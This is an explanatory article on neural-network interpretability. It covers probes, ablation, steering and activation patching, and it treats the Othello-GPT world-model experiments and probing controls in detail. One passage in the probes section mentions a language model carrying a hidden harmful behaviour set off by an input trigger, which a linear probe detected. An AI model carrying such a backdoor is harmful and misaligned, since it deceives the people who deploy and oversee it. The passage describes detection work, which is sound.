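# The limits of intervention as a test of what neural networks understand

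## Reading a network's activations and changing them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers that govern those steps, often billions of them, until the outputs come close to what the designers want, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. The designers therefore understand the training procedure but don't know what the network has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and one of its main tools is intervention. A researcher changes some numbers inside the network while it runs, lets the rest of the computation continue, and observes the effect on the output.

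In this field, "understanding" can mean either a network's grasp of its subject, such as English grammar, a board game or the streets of a city, or researchers' knowledge of how the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. A programmer can know everything about a program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored table of positions, even though the program grasps nothing of the game. A large language model might have a rich grasp of some subject without any researcher having discovered it. Interventions add to what researchers know, and the dispute is over what that knowledge implies about the network's own grasp.

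### From input to output

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The network replaces each identifier with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training.

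These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" starts out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Both parts of a layer add their results to the vector already there. If h is the vector at one position, then after layer ℓ:

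h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A network's activations at a given layer are the numbers it computes there, also called its internal state at that point. For any layer, if f₁ is the computation up to that layer and f₂ is the computation after it, the output for an input x is f₂(f₁(x)). If the state f₁(x) includes the activations at every position in the text, the later layers have no other access to the input. They must use those numbers for anything they compute about grammar, geography or the position on a board.

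A vector of 4,000 numbers, for example, is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and much of the research concerns directions in that space. A direction is also a list of numbers. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (5, 10), that gives 3 + 8 = 11. They study directions because single entries, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, while a direction can sometimes pick out one concept. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

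### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact is known and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. This process does not change the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a direction w and a threshold, and predicts "yes" when the activation's projection onto w exceeds the threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool under the name "probe". In its experiments, linear probes separated the classes increasingly well at deeper layers.

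A probe's accuracy measures how well that probe can recover the fact from that layer. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the choice of probe, the examples used to train it, the network, and the network's own training data. A high score shows that the layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but a low score may mean that the information is missing or only that the probe was too simple to find it.

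Sometimes it is enough to know that information is present in a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour set off by a trigger in the input, and a linear probe that distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A safety filter could act on such a warning without any account of the mechanism behind it. But a probe's success doesn't show whether later layers use the information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

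### Ablation, steering and interchange

The oldest way to find out whether a network uses some part of its state is to take that part away. This is ablation. The researcher sets the chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and sees whether the output suffers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think the average slightly better, since zero has no special meaning for the network. One can also ablate a single direction w by subtracting from the activation h whatever part of it lies along w:

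h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

where h · w is the sum of products described above and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Steering adds a chosen direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the state h, so that h becomes h + αv. A common way to get v is to take the average activation over inputs that show some behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that do not. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts a well-known case in which researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the answer began, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

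Changing a single neuron can be enough to change the sentiment of what a network writes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, discuss a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had one neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones.

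The interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more precise, because the new values come from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda's example concerns how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Adapted slightly, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on a source input, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", and note the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
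3. Run the base input again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved value from the source run.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the new scores with the old ones.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place held information about the landmark that the later layers use. The result usually falls between the two original outputs. Researchers then repeat the procedure at other places to map where the information is.

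The choice of source determines what the experiment tests. The state during "The Colosseum is in" reflects the text's language, the landmark it concerns and the fact that it states a location, and an ablation disturbs all of these together. A source about the Louvre changes only the landmark, while an Italian sentence about the Colosseum changes the language. The copied values also come from a real run, so they tend to leave the network in a less unusual state than zeros would. To be informative, an interchange must copy only part of the state. If the researcher copies a whole layer at every position, the later layers receive no other input, so they will give the source run's answer regardless of how the network works internally.

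### A state of two numbers

A toy case shows why changing a state can reveal something that a probe cannot. Suppose a small network takes in a sentence about a door and answers "open" or "shut". Just before the output, its state consists of two numbers. Every sentence about an open door produces (3, 1), and every sentence about a shut door produces (−3, −1). The output step computes

score = 0 × first number + 4 × second number

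and gives "open" if the score is positive and "shut" if it is negative.

A probe that applies the rule "open if above zero" to either the first or the second number is right every time. A probe with access to both could put its weight on either and still make no mistakes, and more sentences would not help to choose between them. If each number had a little random noise of equal size, a probe on the first would even be more accurate, because that number's two values are further apart.

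Now take a run on a sentence about a shut door and intervene on it.

| Intervention | State | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, −1) | −4 | shut |
| Copy the first number from an "open" run | (3, −1) | −4 | shut |
| Copy the second number from an "open" run | (−3, 1) | 4 | open |
| Copy both numbers | (3, 1) | 4 | open |
| Set the first number to zero | (0, −1) | −4 | shut |
| Set the second number to zero | (−3, 0) | 0 | neither |

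Changing the second number changes the answer, but changing the first has no effect because the output step multiplies it by zero. Steering gives the same result, since adding 2 to the second number turns "shut" into "open" and no amount added to the first will do so. Copying both numbers also changes the answer, but an experimenter who tried only that would not learn which number caused the change.

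Li and colleagues describe the general case by splitting a network's state into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ may contain a good representation of the world while the later layers compute the output from Z₂ alone. This could easily happen in practice, they add, because a state with thousands of dimensions gives even a linear probe many ways to find a pattern that the network never uses.

No sentence puts the network in the state (3, −1) shown in the table, because the two numbers always agree on ordinary inputs. The experiment can separate them only by creating a state that never occurs in normal use.

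### World models and surface statistics

Researchers who look inside a network often hope above all to find a world model. In the informal sense, this is an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the network's inputs, such as a door that sentences describe or the board on which a list of moves is played. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares it to a snow globe and traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it.

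There is no agreed definition of a world model. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using models of the solar system as examples. At the bottom is a table of stored answers, which hardly counts as a model. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can also work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Two people may both say that a network has a world model when one means something like a map and the other something like a simulator.

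The rival explanation is that a network succeeds by using surface statistics without representing the world. Surface statistics are the many correlations in the training data, such as which words tend to follow which. The two kinds of network can behave alike on familiar inputs but differ on new ones. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned to associate rulers with cancer, because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. Another system played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Quanta reports on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, although a consistent internal street map would have made detours easy.

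Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single language model contains both crude rules of thumb and more elaborate mechanisms, so it makes more sense to ask which of them handles a given task than to ask what such models are like in general. Good performance on a test cannot show which one handled the task, since a large enough table of stored answers would also pass. Li and colleagues would drop the word "understands" because they think it leads to misunderstandings. They would ask instead whether a network builds a world model, which they think experiments can settle.

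Kenneth Li had earlier illustrated such an experiment with a story in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). Two friends play the board game Othello by an open window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which cannot see the board, begins to call out its own moves, nearly all of them legal. One day the players find seeds on the windowsill in a grid that matches the current position. While the crow is distracted, one player rearranges the seeds. The crow looks back at the grid and announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

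Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, and makes no claim about whether it understands the game. The parable introduced Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. A network has nothing as visible as the crow's seeds, so the researcher has to work out which activations might represent which square, usually with a probe, and then change them, hoping they are the right ones. If the output then changes just as a world model predicts, the question is whether that shows the network has one.

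## The Othello experiments

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Four discs, two black and two white, start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens at E3, for example, the white disc at E4 lies between two black ones and turns black. White can reply at D3, which turns the black disc at D4 white. A list of moves shows directly which squares hold discs, but working out their colours requires following every flip, and a disc may change colour many times in one game.

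Othello is a convenient place to look for a world model because the "world" is just the board, researchers can compute its true state after any list of moves, and there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported the experiment behind the story of the crow. Its network, Othello-GPT, has become the most widely cited example in the dispute.

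### Training on lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a small transformer with eight layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position in the list of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, where nobody can play. Each token started as a random vector, so the network started with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that a board exists. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides picked legal moves at random, so the best it could do was give every legal move an equal probability. They trained another version on only about 140,000 championship games between human players.

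On games outside its training data, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network and 5.17% for the championship version. To check whether the network was just recalling games, the researchers retrained it without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the retrained network's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

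### Reading the board

The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the activations after each layer, whether a given square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

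Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. The non-linear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, did far better. Their error fell from 11.3% after the trained network's first layer to 1.7% after its seventh.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell was not convinced by the probe results, because a non-linear probe is powerful enough to find patterns of its own. If the activations contained only a compressed copy of the list of moves, the probe itself might learn to work out the board from it. The untrained network partly answers this worry. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet non-linear probes did hardly better on them than linear ones. But training could make the list of moves easier to extract without turning it into a board, so the probes alone could not show whether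 the network represented the board.

### Changing one square

Li and colleagues therefore used the probes to change the network's state. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game and use the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, for example E6 black where it had been white.
3. At a chosen layer, adjust the activation at the latest move in small steps so that the probe reads the new board.
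4. Let the next layer compute, adjust its result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the new board.

Each small step replaces the activation x with

x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the new board, and α sets the size of the step. This is the training of a probe turned round, since the researchers now held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation.

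Editing a single layer was not enough. In one case the researchers changed C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The new colour stayed only after they repeated the edit at later layers, which were still drawing on activations from earlier moves that encoded the original game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add in their 2025 paper on the meaning of "world model" that a transformer may read from and write to its world model at several layers, so an effective edit may have to cover several too. Edits worked best when they started at the fourth layer and covered five layers. Those that began earlier disturbed layers where the representation of the board was not yet reliable, and those that began too late left the network too few layers to work out new moves.

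The test consisted of 2,000 cases. If the edited board allowed nine legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 cases with boards that can occur in legal play, the average was 0.12 errors. The network's predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the edited board. After an edit, the lists of predicted and legal moves are equally long, so each illegal move comes with a missing legal one, and any case with an error scores at least 2. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of these cases had no errors.

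The other 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The predictions still fitted the rules there, with the average falling from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No game in the training data leads to such a board, so the network had no usual moves to reproduce. The result therefore counts against an explanation based on surface statistics, in which an edit only pushes the network into a state typical of some other game and the network then produces the moves that usually follow.

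This is strong evidence that the network has not just memorised positions, but it does not establish that the network has a general grasp of the rules. Whether a move is legal depends on single lines of squares, and every line on an impossible board may be ordinary, so a network with a separate rule for each local pattern could also pass. The edits also create internal states that ordinary inputs may never produce, and researchers disagree about how much that weakens such tests.

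Li and colleagues also used their edits to find out which squares a predicted move depended on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal, namely the opponent's discs in the line and the player's own disc at the end. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. When a move was legal along two lines, breaking one did not remove the prediction, because the other still made the move legal.

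### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had failed in the 2022 work. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white were about 75% accurate. When the discs were instead classified by owner, as "mine" for the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the opponent, linear probes on the same network were up to 99.6% accurate.

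A little arithmetic shows why this change could matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t

If the network's state holds a disc's owner and whose turn it is along different directions, a linear probe for colour would have to multiply the two values, but it can only weight and add them. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product. Coding by owner also suits the task, since the rules are the same for both sides and the network always predicts for whoever moves next. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention component) that drew only on the player's own moves or only on the opponent's. They took this as a warning against projecting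 human preconceptions onto a network. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes the same change of categories look even more important. It compares the probes with a baseline that guesses the board from where the discs were placed, without following any flips. Linear probes for black and white did worse than this baseline. Non-linear probes for black and white closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, while linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92%. On this analysis, much of the apparent success of the original non-linear probes could have come without any record of flips, and the case for a world model is strongest when discs are described as "mine" and "theirs".

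The new probes also simplified the interventions. Instead of many small adjustments, Nanda and colleagues added a direction to the activation at each layer, which is steering in its plainest form. They could flip a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square, or erase it by adding the "empty" direction. On 1,000 test cases, scored as before, their simple additions did at least as well as the older method:

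| Edit | No edit | Adjustment through a non-linear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting it for one of those discs reduced the average error, measured against a board where the disc had not flipped, from 1.69 to 0.49. As in 2022, the researchers had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest this may be because information from earlier layers survives in the residual stream, or because the network repairs its computations after an intervention, as some language models do.

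These results changed Mitchell's mind about whether the network encodes the board. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove them and failed.

The probes use three separate directions for each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that these directions have common parts. Their probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that combines them, from which the separate directions can be recovered. The geometry of the learned parts also matches the layout of the board. Othello-GPT's representation of the board therefore relates the squares to one another, although researchers first found it by probing each square separately.

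### Legal moves before the board

If the network computed its moves from an internal representation of the board, that representation would have to be complete before the moves were. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probes decoded all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's final output step to the activations at each layer to find the earliest layer at which the most probable moves were exactly the legal ones.

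In the first half of a game, the order was mostly as expected. From about move 30, however, the legal moves were sometimes complete at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be complete, or only the squares that made the moves legal. The probes also became less accurate late in the game.

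One explanation is that late positions allow shortcuts. Few empty squares are left, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to predict legal moves from which squares are empty and a little information about what surrounds them. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 in 1,000 cases taken after move 30.

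Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT contains several circuits, groups of parts that together carry out a computation. Alternatively, early layers may make a rough guess that later layers refine using the board. Their comparison of layers can't distinguish between these ideas, because it shows when information becomes readable, not which information the network uses. But it does limit what the edits prove, because the output can respond almost perfectly to a changed board even if the network usually finds some of its late moves another way.

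### Rules for small parts of the board

A person would keep track of an Othello game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few for the dozens of sequential updates that a late position would require, so it has to compute the board position some other way.

In 2024 a group of student researchers proposed that the network computes the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that each cover a small part of it. Mitchell describes one neuron they found. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the state towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores the colours of those discs, so it is sometimes wrong. Other rules may contradict it, but together the rules nearly always produce the right board. The students' proposal was a conjecture about how the network computes ownership,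 and they accepted that its activations encode the board.

Their study also examined how the network gets from the board to a move. It found neurons in the middle layers that respond to particular arrangements of discs that each make a particular move legal, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Interventions confirmed that these neurons affect the prediction of those moves.

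Singh and colleagues then automated the search. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance fell sharply.

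In a more selective test, Singh and colleagues chose, for each square, two patterns of discs that would each make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. Outside the central area of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the targeted pattern and 0.76% of cases with the other. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But the probability stayed above that threshold in over 92% of the targeted cases, and the researchers conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms for predicting moves.

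Their trees leave out, among other things, circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tries to explain those changes with its own rules, each covering a certain number of discs in a certain direction from a square. Nanda had already warned, in *Actually Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, that neurons that seem to respond to a single thing can turn out to be more complicated.

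The network still represents the board even if it relies on local rules. The rules describe how it builds that representation and uses it to produce a move, and the edits work however it does this. An experimenter who flips a square in the representation and sees the right new moves can't tell whether one general procedure checked the lines through that square or dozens of specialised neurons did.

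### Other networks and other rules

Othello-GPT is a single small network, so its representation of the board could be an accident. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as the game, and that the models' features for the board were very similar. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the original experiments. The result makes an accident unlikely. Unlike the original experiments, however, the study compared representations without changing them, so it adds little about how the networks use the board to choose moves.

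Training conditions affect how well a network represents the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each move only to improve the next prediction, ignoring its usefulness at later positions. The myopic network represented the board much less well, which suggests that ordinary training produces part of the board representation because it will be useful later in the game. But the myopic network also trained less stably and ended up worse at the task, so the difference may have other causes.

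In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, the trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant, then trained separate probes for each game. When they used the directions from one game's probes to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game, the edits worked nearly as well as with that game's own probes. This was true even of the variant with disappearing discs, whose directions were only moderately similar to those for ordinary Othello.

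Some opening sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that carries information about which game is being played, and they could steer it to change which rules the network applied to such a sequence. They also trained a network on two copies of ordinary Othello, one with scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two copies looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation, the average was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a rotation fitted to random directions. The representation of the board therefore does not depend on which tokens stand for the squares. But the networks were trained on millions of games of each kind, so the experiments don't show whether a network could adapt its representation of the board to rules that were not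 in its training data.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that a representation of the board is weak evidence that a network has captured the rules by which the board changes. They measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, whereas the 2022 test had looked only at its top choice. The total stays low but grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, in the stage where Nanda and colleagues found the board representation less accurate. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and, among illegal moves, those to an occupied square from those that trap nothing. Cao and colleagues leave to future work the interventions that would test whether this information affects what the network does. They also cite behavioural tests in which a version trained on championship games treated the same board differently when it was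 reached by different moves.

### World model, heuristics or both

Most commentators accept that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board and that editing this encoding changes the model's predictions as the rules require. They disagree about what else a world model requires.

In the letter *Does AI Understand the World*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, calls the work a compelling demonstration that language models build world models. He is comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent, though he regards understanding as a question for philosophy. Beckmann and Queloz treat the network as a good example of a system that tracks a changing state of affairs rather than just storing fixed facts. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and attributes to the network a hidden internal model of the rules as well as the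 board. The edits don't directly test the claim about the rules, since they change only the position.

A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, repeats the caution that a non-linear probe might compute the board by itself, but counters it with the later finding that a linear probe can read the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". Sceptics have mostly conceded this point, and their remaining doubts are about how coherent the network's model is.

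Quanta Magazine takes the sceptical side, comparing researchers who hope to find a coherent Othello board to people who look for a whole elephant and find a bit of snake, a piece of tree and some rope. The comparison fits the patchwork of rules the students described, but is harder to square with a probe that reads nearly every square correctly, or with the shared structure Lee and colleagues found among the board directions.

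Mitchell takes a position between these. Mitchell argues that a world model should capture something causal and abstract about the world, be relevant to the system's task, and be usable without too much work. The interventions show that Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant. But if the conjecture about heuristics is right, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions by adding circles to circles, than like an orrery. Its rules would be specific to this version of the game and of little help on a ten-by-ten board. The MetaOthello results weaken this doubt somewhat, because they show that one representation can serve several sets of rules, but that study did not test a network on a larger board.

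Othello-GPT may have an internal world model and also use a variety of brittle heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that it does both, and they think many networks may do the same. All three worked on the original experiment, and two of them also worked on the 2023 or 2026 probing studies. A network can meet their formal criteria for a world model approximately, in which case the world model explains only part of what the network does. The late-game results are what one would expect from such a mixture, in which the network's representation of the board is available and affects its moves, but simpler cues let it find some of them sooner.

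Mitchell suspects that people also rely on a mixture, but in different proportions. Human memory and processing speed are limited, which may force people to form compact models that carry over to new situations. A network with enough parameters to hold thousands of separate rules is under less pressure to form such models.

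## Why some researchers treat intervention as the gold standard

In the Othello experiments, probes could recover nearly the whole board from the network's activations, but only editing the activations showed that this information affected the network's moves. For neural networks in general, many researchers treat a probe's success as a reason to look closer and an intervention as the real test, much as a link between a drug and recovery is a reason to run a clinical trial. They argue first that a probe can mislead, either by finding information that the network never uses or by learning to compute something that the network doesn't compute itself.

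### Information the network does not use

In their paper on the meaning of "world model", Li and colleagues follow their case of a split state, in which the output ignores the part that represents the world, with a condition that rules it out. Let z be the network's state at some layer, f₂ the computation after it, and g a simple function, such as a linear probe, that extracts a world model from z. The world model is "causally complete" if there is a function φ₂ such that

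f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

In other words, the state affects the output only through the world model. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT, so they also offer a weaker condition,

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

where h picks out one aspect of the output, such as whether a piece of text is favourable.

The toy network that reported whether a door was open shows why these conditions call for an intervention. Its answer depended only on the second of its two numbers. If g picks out the second number, the equation holds for every state. If g picks out the first, the equation still holds for both states that sentences produce and fails only at states such as (3, −1), where the numbers conflict. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on states that no input produces.

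These researchers argue that a representation the network does not use does not help explain how it reaches its answers, and that an engineer who changes that representation to control the network will see no effect.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers has 4,000 adjustable weights, so with fewer training examples than that, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, but this precaution fails if the probe can memorise something the new examples share with the old ones, such as the words that recur across texts.

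Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the problem. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might always be labelled a past-tense verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

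| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task, and it learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% score is therefore poor evidence that ELMo had learned parts of speech. On a second task, linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on, a probe of the same kind scored 92.3% with the real links and 93.0% with arbitrary ones.

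Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier for a probe to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises the design of control tasks. A control task gives a word the same label every time, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table, so control tasks are a strange baseline for a task that depends on context.

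Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

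Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. But a probe on the toy network's unused first number would also pass this kind of control.

### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe itself into a tool for intervention. They worked with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and asked whether it needed various grammatical facts to predict a word. Their procedure was as follows:

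1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

Removing anything from a network's state might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

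| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
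| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could detect the start and end of phrases far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing part-of-speech information (12 labels) lowered its accuracy by over 30 percentage points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not show whether a network uses what the probe finds. They found no correlation between how accurately probes detected a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it, though six properties are too few to say much about a correlation.

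Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right so often. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. They therefore found only that the final step of one task did not need the information, which doesn't show that BERT never uses it.

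The removal method has improved since. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original method with two newer ones on three properties. With the original method, removing two of the properties did less harm than removing random directions, so those tests gave no evidence that the network used them. This never happened with the newer methods, which remove information more precisely.

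### Causes as handles

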